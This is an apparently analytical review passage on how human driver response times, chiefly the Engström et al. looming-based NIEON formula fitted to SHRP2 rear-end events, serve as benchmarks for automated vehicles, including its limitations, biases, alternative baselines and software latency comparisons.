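| Reason for exclusion | Events removed | Events left |
|---|---|---|
| (4 crashes and 56 near-crashes examined) | | 60 |
| Driver did not respond (1 crash, 4 near-crashes) | 5 | 55 |
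| Eyes off the road during the conflict | 14 | 41 |
| Drowsy driver | 1 | 40 |
| No usable looming measurement | 3 | 37 |
| Event selected by mistake | 1 | 36 |

The final sample is just under 1% of the pool, and at most three of its events are crashes. The five drivers who never responded had no response time to fit, although they may be the most important cases for safety.

The largest exclusion was meant to limit the reference to attentive drivers. The researchers used the glance coding in SHRP2 to remove any event in which the driver looked away from the windscreen or closed their eyes at any point between the onset and the first visible reaction. This rule probably removes slow responses more often than fast ones, because a driver who takes two seconds to react has more time to glance away than one who takes half a second. To identify impairment, they used a SHRP2 variable that covers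 sleepiness, alcohol and other drugs.

In 25 of the 36 events, the lead vehicle braked unexpectedly in the lane. Some of these were in stop-and-go traffic, or began with the lead vehicle changing lanes. In four events, the lead vehicle was turning off the road and stopped before it had cleared the lane. In the other seven, it was already stopped or slow somewhere unexpected, such as the middle of a freeway, and the driver behind assumed it was moving normally.

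### Marking the three moments

For each event, annotators marked the stimulus onset, the end of the build-up and the start of the manoeuvre. The ramp-up time runs from the onset to the end of the build-up, and the response time runs from the onset to the start of the manoeuvre.

The onset is the first surprising evidence, and annotators identify it using written rules meant to limit their discretion. There are rules for brake lights and one for deceleration, which is surprising if it exceeds 3 metres per second squared or if the driver behind had no reason to expect the leader to slow. The deceleration must also be visible, which the researchers define as looming above 0.005 radians per second. With a leader 1.8 metres wide and a closing speed of 5 metres per second, looming reaches that level at a distance of about 42 metres. For a leader that is already stopped or slow, the onset is the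 first surprising looming that the driver could see. For one that stops while turning off, it is the first surprising braking, the first surprising brake light or the full stop, whichever comes first.

The ramp-up ends when looming reaches 0.05 radians per second, ten times the visibility limit. In the same example, that happens at about 13 metres. Engström and colleagues chose this level to represent the point where the driver can be certain that the gap is closing. If looming is already that strong at the onset, for instance because the leader brakes very close ahead, the ramp-up time is zero.

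A computer program measured looming by following the left and right edges of the lead vehicle from frame to frame. The researchers then converted the vehicle's width in the image into a visual angle:

angle = 2 × arctan(image width ÷ (2 × focal length))

Tracking how fast this angle grows does not require distance or speed measurements, so the patchy SHRP2 radar data do not affect the looming values. Windscreen wipers and flickering turn signals at night sometimes disrupted the program, but it worked in most events.

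Two annotators separately marked the onset and end of the build-up. If their marks differed by 300 milliseconds or more, they settled the value through discussion. Otherwise, the first annotator chose the final value after considering the second annotator's mark. Differences of almost 300 milliseconds, nearly half the shortest response time the finished formula gives, could therefore pass without discussion.

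Annotators used plots of the car's acceleration to find the start of the manoeuvre. Starting from the driver's first visible reaction, which SHRP2 coders had already marked, they looked for the first braking or steering in response to the conflict. A driver who was already slowing gently for a junction counted as responding only when the deceleration began to increase.

When a driver brakes early, the braking slows the growth of looming. Looming may then reach the 0.05 threshold late, and the ramp-up time would partly measure the driver's own response. In five of the 36 events, the driver responded before looming reached the threshold. The researchers fitted a quadratic curve to the looming from one second before the onset until the response, and extended it to estimate when looming would have reached 0.05 if the driver had not responded.

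Under a different rule in the same paper's appendix, annotators should set the ramp-up time to zero if early braking keeps looming from reaching 0.05. That would put a slow conflict that the driver resolved in good time in the same class as the most abrupt ones. The description of the 36 events mentions only the extrapolation, so the appendix rule may never have applied to them, but anyone repeating the procedure will have to choose between the two.

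### The formula

The straight line that best fits the 36 events is, in seconds:

response time = 0.63 + 0.47 × ramp-up time

If the danger is obvious at once, the formula gives a response time of 0.63 seconds. Each second of ramp-up adds 0.47 seconds. For the longest ramp-up time in the sample, 2.2 seconds, the formula gives about 1.66 seconds. Green's 1.25 seconds for brake lights corresponds to a ramp-up time of 1.3 seconds, so his value is too long for conflicts that develop faster and too short for slower ones.

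The correlation between ramp-up time and response time is 0.55, so the fitted line accounts for about 30% of the variation in response times. Two drivers in conflicts that develop equally fast can therefore respond at quite different times. The estimates are also uncertain because there are only 36 events. A standard calculation from the published figures gives 95% confidence intervals of about 0.27 to 0.74 for the correlation and about 0.2 to 0.7 for the slope. The data are therefore good evidence that response time increases with ramp-up time, but weaker evidence of how much.

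Both times start at the marked onset, which could also have strengthened the correlation. If an annotator marks the onset 0.3 seconds too early, the ramp-up time and the response time both become 0.3 seconds longer. Such errors would produce some correlation even if drivers paid no attention to how fast the conflict developed. This is one reason a check on data with a known onset matters.

The response times are also more spread out at long ramp-up times than at short ones, and a single line gives only the average. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) explains that Waymo can make its standard stricter or more lenient by changing the constant in its formula, 0.63, and compares this to choosing a different percentile of human drivers. The comparison is only rough, because the same change corresponds to different percentiles in fast and slow conflicts. Lowering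 the constant by 0.2 seconds makes the reference driver 0.2 seconds faster everywhere, which is a larger change relative to the spread among drivers at short ramp-up times than at long ones.

### A worked example with two gaps

Suppose two cars travel at 20 metres per second, and the leader, which is 1.8 metres wide, brakes without warning at 5 metres per second squared. Its brake lights come on at once and are surprising, so the clock starts at that moment. Until the driver behind responds, after t seconds:

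closing speed = 5t

distance = starting gap − 2.5t²

looming = 1.8 × 5t ÷ (starting gap − 2.5t²)²

The ramp-up time is the value of t at which looming equals 0.05. Rearranging gives:

180t = (starting gap − 2.5t²)²

With a starting gap of 30 metres, or a time gap of 1.5 seconds, the solution is t = 2.07. The left side is then 180 × 2.07 = 373, and the right side is (30 − 10.7)² = 372. The formula gives:

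response time = 0.63 + 0.47 × 2.07 = 1.60 seconds

With a gap of 15 metres, the solution is t = 0.92, since 180 × 0.92 and (15 − 2.1)² are both about 166. The response time is:

response time = 0.63 + 0.47 × 0.92 = 1.06 seconds

At half the gap, the reference driver responds about half a second sooner. In the 30-metre case, the driver responds before looming reaches 0.05, so 2.07 seconds is the time looming would have taken to reach that level without a response, as in the five extrapolated events. The formula predicts a response before the end of the ramp-up whenever the ramp-up lasts more than about 1.2 seconds.

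The faster response does not make the shorter gap safer. When the driver who started 30 metres behind the leader begins to slow, the cars are 23.6 metres apart and the time to collision is about 3 seconds. For the driver who started 15 metres behind, the figures are 12.2 metres and 2.3 seconds. To stop without touching the leader, the first driver must then brake at about 5.3 metres per second squared and the second at about 5.9. The formula gives only the time at which the driver responds, so whether this reference driver crashes depends on a separate assumption about how hard the driver brakes.

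According to the formula, drivers also respond slightly sooner to a truck than to a car that brakes in the same way, because the truck is wider. Behind a truck 2.5 metres wide at the 30-metre gap, looming reaches 0.05 after 1.85 seconds, and the response time falls to 1.50 seconds.

### The check against simulator experiments

Engström and colleagues tested the formula on four driving simulator studies in which a lead vehicle braked unexpectedly: Engström, Aust and Viström (2010), Aust, Engström and Viström (2013), Markkula (2014) and Nilsson and colleagues (2018). The drivers went through the event several times, so the researchers used only the first occurrence, when it was still a surprise. They calculated ramp-up times from the published speeds, gaps and braking, and entered them into the formula without adjusting it.

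| Study | Drivers | Speed of follower / leader (km/h) | Time gap (s) | Lead braking (g) | Ramp-up time (s) | Observed response (s) | Predicted response (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nilsson and colleagues | 10 | 80 / 48 | 1.3 | 0.60 | 0.7 | 1.04 | 0.94 |
| Markkula | 48 | 80 / 80 | 1.5 | 0.35 | 2.9 | 1.82 | 2.02 |
| Engström, Aust and Viström | 20 | 70 / 80 | 1.5 | 0.51 | 2.6 | 2.18 | 1.87 |
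| Aust, Engström and Viström | 8 | 90 / 90 | 2.5 | 0.55 | 3.6 | 3.16 | 2.36 |

Ramp-up time, unlike the time gap, reflects the relative speed of the two vehicles. Drivers in the 2010 and 2018 studies had similar time gaps, but the average response in 2010 took twice as long. When the leader began to brake, it was already 32 km/h slower than the follower in the 2018 study, so the gap was closing fast, whereas in the 2010 study it was still pulling away. The calculation from the worked example, with these speeds and a leader 1.8 metres wide, reproduces all four ramp-up times to within a tenth of a second.

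Engström and colleagues report an R² of 0.62 for the predictions, though the rounded figures in the table give 0.66. An R² of 1 would mean perfect predictions, and 0 would mean predictions no better than the average of the four studies. Green's constant 1.25 seconds gives about −1.1, so the formula predicts these experiments far better. The looming model of Markkula and colleagues, who studied about ten times as many recorded events, did somewhat better than the formula on the same four averages, with an R² of 0.73.

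The test is still small, with four averages from 86 drivers. Only the study by Nilsson and colleagues, with ten drivers, has a ramp-up time within the range of the SHRP2 sample, and there the prediction is 0.1 seconds too short. The other three studies test the line beyond the data it was fitted to. Its predictions are tolerably close at ramp-up times of 2.6 and 2.9 seconds, but at 3.6 seconds the prediction is 0.8 seconds shorter than the observed average. In a conflict that develops that slowly, an automated system could respond later than the reference driver and still respond sooner than the drivers in the experiment did on average. Each of the four studies involved Engström or Markkula, so the test used new data but was not done by an outside group.

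### What the researchers concede

Engström and colleagues list the small sample as a limitation and attribute it to the manual work. The line mostly describes drivers behind a leader that brakes in the lane. Only four events involve a leader stopping while turning off, and seven involve a slow or stationary leader, which is too few to reliably check whether the line is the same for all three types of conflict.

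The researchers also accept that the marks depend on annotators' judgement about whether a driver would have expected the leader to slow and which change in acceleration is the response. They think this imprecision accounts for some of the unexplained variation. Differences that the formula leaves out, such as age, experience, fatigue and visibility, may also contribute. The researchers could not observe whether a driver who was looking ahead was thinking about something else, so some inattentive drivers may remain in the sample.

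They call the 0.05 threshold "somewhat arbitrary". A lower threshold would include more events, because looming would reach it more often, and they balanced this against how well the line fitted. They therefore used the same 36 events to choose the threshold and to measure the fit, which tends to make a correlation look stronger than it would in a fresh sample. The coefficients 0.63 and 0.47 also apply only to this threshold. With a threshold of 0.03, the ramp-up time at the 30-metre gap in the example would be 1.71 seconds instead of 2.07.

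Finally, the formula assumes one distinct emergency response, but many drivers ease off the accelerator when something looks odd and brake hard only later. Engström and colleagues argue that a single response is a fair description of urgent conflicts. However, the formula does not account for a driver's caution before the conflict begins, or for moving a foot to the brake early as a precaution.

### Refits, automation and outside tests

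No one appears to have refitted the formula since. Engström and colleagues published the first version in August 2022, and the revised paper has the same 36 events and coefficients. *Knowing When to Move* (Bontje, van Waveren and colleagues, 2026) reviews 28 publications that model decisions in traffic as accumulating evidence, with a last search in October 2026. Apart from the paper by Engström and colleagues, none of them refits the formula or applies the annotation procedure to new recordings. The formula is still relatively well tested for this literature, because the reviewers found that most of the models had not been tried on data other than those used to fit them.

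An automated version exists, but it does not provide independent support. Engström and colleagues demonstrated it on a car that cuts in from the next lane. The program computes surprise by comparing that car's position with the one a learned model predicted a second earlier, and feeds the result into an accumulator. The researchers set the accumulator using cut-in response times that they generated with the hand-annotated method. As Bontje and colleagues point out, the accumulator has been fitted only to the output of the simpler model. Any error in the simpler model passes into the automated one.

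Other work covers separate parts of the procedure. Liu and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the formula, study how to detect braking automatically, which would replace one of the three manual marks. *Comparing Waymo's 'Surprise'-Based Metrics with Classic Surrogate Safety Metrics*, Mao's 2026 thesis at Chalmers University of Technology, calculates surprise in road traffic and compares it with measures such as time to collision. It concerns finding dangerous situations and does not test the response-time formula.

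Outside tests of the broader idea that braking depends on urgency are easier to find. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) fits a looming-based model to how people brake after they take over from driver assistance. For drivers left out of the fit, the model reproduced the distance to the vehicle ahead about as well as a standard car-following model. This supports looming as an input, but the model describes continuous braking and has no ramp-up time, so it cannot confirm the 0.63 or the 0.47.

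Waymo's newer reference driver, ReD, replaces the formula with a simulation of the driver. *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2025) sets its parameters by hand and compares its braking behind a lead vehicle with the pooled experiments in which response time grew with the time gap. In one simulation, with a 1.5-second gap at 15 metres per second, the simulated driver took 1.4 seconds in total, with 0.6 to perceive the lead vehicle's braking, 0.6 to accumulate enough surprise and 0.2 to move the foot.

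At gaps from 0.5 to 1.5 seconds, ReD's response time stayed at about one second. The formula's response time almost doubles over the same range, from 0.86 to 1.60 seconds, when both cars travel at 20 metres per second and the leader brakes at 5 metres per second squared. The conditions for the two do not match exactly. Schumann and colleagues suggest that accumulation needs a minimum time, however strong the evidence, and say that the human data in the literature do not cover gaps as short as half a second. At such gaps, an automated system that responds in 0.9 seconds could be faster than one of Waymo's reference drivers, ReD, and slower than the other, the formula.

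## Which drivers and which conflicts the human data represent

The response-time formula describes drivers who were sober, awake and watching the road, and who responded. An automated vehicle replaces all kinds of drivers, including those reading messages. Whether a system is better than a human driver therefore depends on which drivers the comparison includes and which conflicts were recorded.

### Four human standards

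One possible standard is the whole driving population, including drunk and sleepy drivers, with each driver weighted by how much they drive. A crash rate is the natural way to measure it. Another standard is the average driver, usually represented by a single typical value such as a mean response time. NIEON is stricter because it excludes impaired drivers and anyone who looked away. Regulators' "competent and careful" driver also slows down or drops back before anything has gone wrong.

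A hypothetical group of drivers shows how far apart these standards can be. In the earlier conflict, both cars travel at 20 metres per second, 30 metres apart, and the leader brakes to a standstill at 5 metres per second squared. The formula gives an attentive driver a response time of 1.6 seconds. Suppose 100 drivers face this conflict, none can brake harder than 8 metres per second squared, and everyone who can avoid the crash brakes exactly as hard as necessary.

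| Response time (s) | Drivers | Of these, looked away | Braking needed (m/s²) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 20 | 0 | 4.3 | avoids |
| 1.5 | 30 | 0 | 5.0 | avoids |
| 1.8 | 30 | 0 | 5.9 | avoids |
| 2.1 | 15 | 10 | 7.1 | avoids narrowly |
| 2.4 | 5 | 5 | 9.1 | crashes |

Whether a system responds faster than NIEON does not determine whether it is safer than people. The average response time is 1.7 seconds for all 100 drivers and 1.6 for the 85 who kept their eyes on the road. A driver at either average avoids the crash, yet five of the 100 crash. An automated system that always takes 1.8 seconds is slower than both averages but would prevent all five crashes. Another system might respond in one second nine times out of ten and fail to detect the lead vehicle the tenth time. It usually responds much faster than NIEON, but it crashes ten times in 100, twice as often as the people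 do.

The careful driver keeps a gap of 50 metres, at which even someone who takes 2.4 seconds to respond needs to brake at only 4.8 metres per second squared. Judged against this driver, the automated system's choice of gap matters more than its response time.

People have already disagreed over which standard to apply to a real crash, though not a rear-end one. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo robotaxi hit a child who ran out from behind a parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. According to Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?* (2026), Waymo said the incident showed the safety benefit of its system, and defenders argued that a human driver would have hit the child at a higher speed. The safety researcher Phil Koopman holds that a careful and competent driver would have slowed down before the child appeared, given the crossing guard and the double-parked cars. The essay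 sympathises with Koopman but points out that while a system waits to meet a higher bar for approval, people do the driving instead, and some of them are impaired.

Other critics consider NIEON too strict. Olleja's (2026) doctoral thesis at Chalmers University of Technology, *Driving Behavior and Safety Targets*, describes a driver whose eyes are always on the threat as superhuman. Such a standard could hold back systems that would reduce crashes overall. This is a fair objection to using NIEON as a pass mark, but only the unbroken attention is superhuman. The response times are an average over ordinary drivers who happened to be looking, so many attentive people would respond sooner in any given conflict.

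A regulator could instead set the human baseline at a percentile, for example a driver who does better than 80% of others. Olleja proposed this with colleagues but now warns that it becomes too strict when a standard combines several measures. If three measures were independent and a driver had to be in the best 20% on each, only 0.8% of drivers would pass (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008). *Exploring the Potential Safety Impact of Automated Driving Systems Using Naturalistic Data*, a 2026 Virginia Tech dissertation, notes that choosing a human baseline is difficult partly because some drivers are safer than others, even among sober, attentive people.

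### Glances and rear-end crashes

Engström and colleagues excluded events in which the driver looked away, which is a main cause of rear-end crashes. The best evidence on this comes from SHRP2 itself. *Analysis of Naturalistic Driving Study Data* (Victor, Dozza and colleagues, 2015) compared 46 crashes and 211 near-crashes behind a lead vehicle with ordinary driving by the same people on the same trips.

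Where drivers were looking predicted crashes and near-crashes much better than what they were doing. The strongest single predictor was the share of time the driver's eyes were off the road between three seconds and one second before the crash or closest approach. Among activities, texting stood out, with the odds of a crash or near-crash 5.6 times as high as without it (95% interval 2.2 to 14.5). Talking or listening on a phone had an odds ratio of 0.1, and nobody in the sample crashed during a call. Victor and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that people on the phone looked away mostly to check mirrors and traffic, and that such glances fit the driving situation better than glances at a screen.

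The drivers who crashed typically looked away just before the gap began to close and did not look back until it was too late. Most of these glances lasted less than two seconds, the limit that US guidelines set for glances at in-car displays. Long glances are individually more dangerous, but they are rare, so short ones account for more crashes. Drivers who looked away almost never crashed if the time gap was more than two seconds when the glance began.

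The conflict in the table shows why the gap matters. Suppose the driver looks away for 1.5 seconds just as the leader starts to brake, and brakes 0.4 seconds after looking back. At a gap of 20 metres, or one second, the driver brakes 0.15 seconds too late to avoid a collision, even with the hardest possible braking. At 40 metres, the driver can stop in time by braking at 4.8 metres per second squared.

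Bärgman, Lisovskaja and colleagues (2015), in *How does glance behavior influence crash and injury risk?*, estimated the effect of glances by replaying 37 of the crashes and 186 of the near-crashes. They removed each driver's evasive manoeuvre by holding the car's speed constant from the first visible reaction. They then added a simulated driver, who might be glancing away from the road when the time to collision fell to 10 seconds and who braked hard 0.4 seconds after looking back. The glance lengths came either from normal driving or from people tuning a radio by hand.

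| Simulated glances | Eyes on the road | Average crash probability |
|---|---|---|
| Normal driving | 80% | 1.8% |
| Tuning a radio | 30% | 8.0% |
| Tuning a radio, with no glances of two seconds or longer | 30% | 5.0% |
| Tuning a radio, with every glance 10% longer | 30% | 9.3% |

Tuning a radio is riskier than normal driving mostly because drivers look away from the road 70% of the time instead of 20%, a factor of 3.5. Longer glances account for the rest of the difference. Without the long glances, the risk during radio tuning is lower but still almost three times that of normal driving.

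The simulation cannot show what proportion of real crashes glances cause, because looking away is the only thing in it that delays the driver. Its absolute values also depend on how the conflict starts. The estimated injury risk more than doubled when Bärgman and colleagues started the conflict at a time to collision of 5 seconds instead of 10, although the tasks stayed in the same order. An older US study of about 100 instrumented cars gives a rough figure for the share of real crashes. According to *Assessing the Effects of Driving Inattention on Relative Crash Risk*, inattention, including drowsiness, contributed to 78% of the study's crashes of all kinds and 65% of its near-crashes.

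Drivers also crash while paying attention. In a significant proportion of the events that Victor and colleagues examined, the driver watched the road throughout the last 12 seconds or looked away only early in that period. They suggested short gaps, mistaken expectations and poor braking as possible reasons, but did not investigate these events systematically.

A model of the whole driving population therefore has to include glances away from the road, and a fixed delay is not enough. Olleja and co-workers studied more than 6,000 hours of driving with cameras that tracked the driver's gaze. Drivers seldom began to look away once the time to collision had fallen below about 3 to 5 seconds, but they adapted much less to short gaps. Their glances were somewhat shorter at a time gap of 0.7 seconds than at 3.1 seconds. This reduced the estimated crash risk at the shorter gap by about 25%, but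 the risk was still far higher than at long gaps. The drivers were paid to drive and collect data, so other drivers may be less careful.

### What a full distribution would add

A single reference value describes when a typical driver responds, but crashes depend mostly on the slowest responses. In the invented group, if the gap were 25 metres instead of 30, every driver who takes longer than 2.0 seconds would crash. If response times stayed the same, 20 of the 100 drivers would crash instead of five. Real drivers respond sooner at shorter gaps, so the true increase would be smaller. A driver with the average response time of 1.7 seconds would avoid the crash at both gaps, so an estimate based only on the average would be zero crashes.

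Engström and colleagues found the usual skewed distribution, with many response times close together and a long tail of slow ones, but they fitted only the average. Their sample of 36 is also too small to show the tail properly. If one driver in 100 responds extremely late, a random sample of that size has a 70% chance (0.99 to the power of 36) of including no such driver. An average leaves out people who never respond, since they have no response time, whereas a distribution can include them. This omission is large, because in McLaughlin's *Analytic Assessment of Collision Avoidance Systems and Driver Dynamic Performance* (2007), the car showed no braking response in 10 of 13 recorded rear-end crashes.

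For each of the 13 crashes and 70 near-crashes, McLaughlin also calculated the time between when a warning system would have sounded and when braking had to begin. He then used a distribution of response times to estimate what share of drivers could have responded within that time. Three warning systems gave 50% to 70% of drivers enough time, but they sounded too often to be practical. The same method works for an automated vehicle and can produce results such as "the system avoids a crash that 15% of drivers would have had". The estimates depended heavily on which distribution he assumed and how hard he assumed people brake, so uncertainty about the distribution's tail would make the result uncertain too.

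### How the selection of events shifts the average

The SHRP2 programs that search for hard braking do not flag drivers who notice trouble early and slow gently. In the invented group, only the 20 drivers who respond slowest have to brake harder than 6.4 metres per second squared, the main trigger's threshold. The database would then contain 15 near-crashes and five crashes, with an average response time of 2.2 seconds, compared with 1.7 seconds for the whole group. A system that responds in 1.8 seconds would appear 0.4 seconds faster than the average driver, though it is 0.1 seconds slower.

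Restricting the sample to attentive drivers does not remove this bias. Of the 20 recorded drivers, the five who had their eyes on the road all took 2.1 seconds to respond, while the 85 attentive drivers in the whole group averaged 1.6 seconds. The error shrinks if some quick drivers brake harder than they need to, as frightened people do, and are therefore recorded. If ten of those who responded in 1.5 seconds had done so, the attentive drivers in the database would average 1.7 seconds, which is 0.1 seconds too long. The size of the bias depends on how often quick drivers overreact, which can't be estimated from the recordings because they leave out the quick drivers who didn't overreact.

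Engström and colleagues excluded cases with inattention, missing responses or mild conflicts. This lowers the average response time because it mainly removes drivers who responded late. It doesn't correct for drivers who responded early, whose absence from the database raises the average.

Nobody has measured the net effect, but comparing the formula with simulator experiments offers a clue, because simulators record every participant, however gently they brake. If hard-braking selection dominated, the formula should predict longer response times than those measured in the simulators. It predicted shorter ones in three of the four experiments, which is mildly reassuring, although most of those predictions were extrapolations.

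If the human reference is too slow, a mediocre system will pass the test. A reference that is too fast makes the test stricter than its makers intended, which is the safer mistake unless it keeps a useful system off the road.

### Whether near-crashes can stand in for crashes

Researchers add near-crashes to their small samples of crashes, and near-crashes make up nearly all of the events behind the formula. Guo, Klauer and colleagues (2010), in *Task 3-Evaluating the Relationship Between Near-Crashes and Crashes*, defended this practice using the 100-car data. They found a strong relationship between how often a factor contributed to crashes and how often it contributed to near-crashes. Pooling the two made estimates of the risk from such factors more precise but consistently too low, so texting, for example, is probably at least as dangerous as it looks in pooled data.

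The replays by Bärgman and colleagues lend some support. With normal glances, the average crash probability was 2.0% in the events that had ended in a crash and 1.7% in the near-crashes, a difference that was not statistically significant. They see this as evidence that a crash is a near-crash in which the glance and the braking happened to coincide badly. But with only 37 crashes, the test could easily miss a real difference, and the medians are further apart, at 1.3% and 0.8%.

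Ronald Knipling, a truck-safety researcher, rejects the practice. In *Naturalistic Driving Events*, he argues that mixed collections of crashes and lesser events are not known or likely to represent crashes that injure or kill, and probably misrepresent their causes. He was mainly criticizing research linking truck drivers' working hours to safety, but his argument also covers other mixed collections.

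Specific evidence supports him on rear-end conflicts. *Internal validation of near-crashes in naturalistic driving studies* reports two tests on the 100-car data, based on extreme value statistics. Both found a severe discrepancy for near-crashes in which the instrumented car was about to strike the vehicle ahead, which is the type of event the response-time formula comes from.

Real crashes also differ from near-crashes in how they come about. Olleja and co-workers replayed SHRP2 near-crashes with a driver who never responds, which should produce the worst possible outcome. The simulated crashes were still milder than those in a German database of investigated crashes, where the speed differences were much larger. In more than half of the German crashes, the lead vehicle had not braked, and the following car ran into something slow or stationary. The replays excluded such cases by design,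 which explains part of the gap in severity. The formula also underrepresents them, since only seven of the 36 events behind it have a slow or stationary leader.

The SHRP2 crashes are minor as well. None of those sampled by Victor and colleagues changed a car's speed by more than 8 metres per second, and they advise caution about more severe crashes. Researchers could also separate near-crashes by severity instead of treating them as a single class. *Re-evaluating the Use of Near-Crashes as Surrogates for Crashes* (2026) describes a study that rated 2,000 SHRP2 near-crashes by severity to test them against crashes.

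Near-crashes are a reasonable source for how soon an attentive driver brakes, since almost every near-crash contains a response to measure, but they are poor evidence of how often drivers fail to respond, because a driver who fails to respond usually crashes. Knipling's objection therefore weakens estimates for the whole population more than it weakens NIEON.

### Older cars and newer recordings

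Few of the SHRP2 volunteers' cars are likely to have had automatic emergency braking. McLaughlin described systems that brake fully on their own as only just reaching the market in 2007, three years before the volunteers began driving for the study. The recordings therefore show mostly human braking, but in older cars. Victor and colleagues expected automatic emergency braking to prevent many crashes like those in their sample, and adaptive cruise control to help by lengthening the average gap. An automated driving system that is safer than the SHRP2 drivers were in their cars may not be safer than the same people would be in new ones.

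In newer recordings, the car may be doing some of the driving. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* draws on 16,446 clips from 364 people who took over from driver assistance. In 65.6% of the reviewed takeovers that involved braking or steering, the person began to act before the assistance switched off. A response time measured from the car's deceleration, as in the SHRP2 studies, could therefore be the assistance system's rather than the driver's. Only detailed logs of the pedals and the assistance system can separate the two.

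Supervising a system is also a different task from driving. In 2,031 of these events, the car was still closing on a lead vehicle when the assistance switched off. In 78.5% of those, the minimum time to collision was lower in the five seconds after the switch-off than in the five seconds before it. Researchers therefore cannot simply add such events to the SHRP2 sample to update it.

### Other kinds of conflict

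Results from rear-end conflicts may not hold in other situations, as Victor and colleagues note about their own finding on phone calls. Drivers brake almost automatically when the image of the vehicle ahead grows, but noticing a red light takes thought, and a phone conversation might impair that even if it does no harm behind a lead vehicle.

Head-on conflicts show the limits of rear-end data most clearly. Braking at once is nearly always right when a vehicle ahead brakes hard, but there is a reason to wait when an oncoming car drifts across the centre line, because its driver may steer back. Muttart, Dinakar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Driver Responses in Head-On Conflicts*, combined simulator and naturalistic data on such events. When the other car crossed the line 2.5 seconds before impact, drivers braked on average about 1.5 seconds after the crossing, or 1.0 second before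 impact. When it crossed about 3.5 seconds before impact, they waited about 0.7 seconds longer, braking about 2.2 seconds after the crossing, or 1.3 seconds before impact.

Response times also varied more when drivers had more time, with a standard deviation of about half the mean. Many drivers steered rather than braked. They steered right if the right side was clear, but if there was any obstacle there, they rarely did and were likely to steer left. When the oncoming driver returned to the correct lane, late responses were associated with successful avoidance.

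The rear-end formula gives a response time of at most about 1.7 seconds within the range of conflicts it was fitted to. A person who waits 2.2 seconds for an oncoming car to correct looks slow by that standard. An automated system that always responds faster than that standard could swerve into the path of a car that was about to return to its lane.

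## Measuring an automated vehicle's response with different sensors

Researchers timing a human driver's response have to infer from video and deceleration what the driver was responding to. This is partly easier with an automated vehicle, because it logs its sensor data and commands. But the two response times are comparable only if they are measured between the same start and end points, and the earliest possible start for the vehicle depends on its sensors.

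### From the leader's brakes to the follower's

After the leader begins to slow, a sensor on the following vehicle must take a new measurement. Many lidars, which measure distance with laser pulses, scan ten times a second, so up to 0.1 seconds can pass before the next scan. Software then detects the leader in the data and tracks it, matching it with earlier detections to estimate its speed. Next, the software predicts the leader's position over the coming seconds and plans a speed and path. The computer sends a brake command, brake pressure builds, and the car starts to slow.

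*Approaching Current Challenges in Developing a Software Stack for Fully Autonomous Driving* (2025) calls the total delay from sensor input to actuator output the end-to-end latency. Published measurements often leave out one or both ends. *A Faster and More Reliable Middleware for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) gives timings for Autoware.Universe, an open-source ADS, on a full-size vehicle with a lidar and seven cameras. The timings run from when the software received the sensor data to the driving decision, so they exclude the time needed to capture that data and to apply the brakes.

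| Stage | Mean (ms) | 99th percentile (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the sensor data | 91 | 158 |
| Working out the vehicle's own position | 31 | 91 |
| Perception, including detection and tracking | 281 | 521 |
| Planning | 119 | 267 |
| Total | 522 | 1,037 |

The published totals are sums of the four stages. Summing gives the correct mean, but it gives the correct 99th percentile only if all four stages are slow at the same time. If the stages vary independently, a rough calculation gives a 99th percentile of about 0.8 seconds instead of 1.04. The published maximum for perception is also slightly lower than its 99th percentile, which is impossible, so the slowest times are uncertain.

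*COLA* (2023), which examines Autoware and Baidu's Apollo software, identifies the slowest responses as the key factor in driving safety. At 20 metres per second, a vehicle that takes 0.8 seconds to decide travels 5.6 metres further before braking than one that takes the mean of 0.52 seconds. *COLA* measures response time from the event itself, such as the lead vehicle's deceleration, so its figures include the wait for the next sensor reading.

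In the Autoware measurements, moving data between programs took 369 of the 522 milliseconds on average. The researchers built a faster way to pass the data but installed it in only one module. They estimated that using it throughout would save 232 milliseconds. Much of the delay therefore comes from how engineers connect the programs and has little to do with the difficulty of recognising a braking car.

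*A Containerized Microservice Architecture for a ROS 2 Autonomous Driving Software* (2024) also counts idle time, when data wait for a program's next scheduled run. It treats the age of the sensor data behind an output as the reaction time. The two are equivalent only if the software can act on the first measurement after the leader brakes. When a leader brakes at 5 metres per second squared, the gap shrinks by only 2.5 centimetres in the first 0.1 seconds, and the software may need several scans to distinguish this change from noise. Three more scans, at 0.1 seconds each, would add 0.3 seconds not included in the latency figure.

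*A Review of Autonomous Road Vehicle Integrated Approaches* (2021) cites Hamberg and colleagues' 2015 study of braking at 120 km/h. An automated system needed about 170 milliseconds to sense that it had to brake and 200 milliseconds for the braking itself, compared with 700 milliseconds in total for a person. Green gives about the same time, 0.7 seconds, for a driver who already expects to brake, so the person was unusually well prepared.

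If one lidar scan is enough, these figures suggest that a car running Autoware would begin to slow roughly 0.77 seconds after the leader. This includes an average wait of 50 milliseconds for the next scan and 200 milliseconds for the brakes. For attentive people, the response-time formula gives 0.63 seconds in the most abrupt conflicts and 1.6 seconds in the worked example with a 30-metre gap. By this estimate, Autoware would be slower than an attentive person in the first case and much faster in the second.

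The estimate applies to one open-source system on one vehicle, and commercial systems may be faster. It is also an average, with no guaranteed upper limit. Engineers can record delays in Autoware with several tools, including one that detects missed deadlines while the system runs. But *Toward the Right Analytical Model and System Software for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) concludes that no combination of existing methods can yet fully guarantee the safety of a whole system.

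### Published response times for cars on the road

Response times for complete vehicles are harder to find. When Schoettle (2017), in *Sensor Fusion*, compared the stopping distances of human drivers and automated vehicles, he had no published response times for the vehicles. He used 1.6 seconds on dry roads and 2.5 on wet ones for human drivers. For automated vehicles, he assumed 0.5 and 0.75 seconds, based on conversations with people familiar with the technology. Because he assumed these values, his stopping distances aren't evidence that automated vehicles respond faster.

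Researchers have measured adaptive cruise control, a driver assistance system, much more thoroughly than automated driving. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre drove cars equipped with it in lines on public roads and a test track and published the recordings, described in *openACC* (2020). To estimate a car's response time, the researchers compared the curve of its speed difference from the car ahead with the curve of its own acceleration. They shifted one curve in time until the two matched best and used the size of the shift as the response time. This measure runs from when the speeds begin to differ to when the car's acceleration changes to match, so it includes the delay in the brakes or engine.

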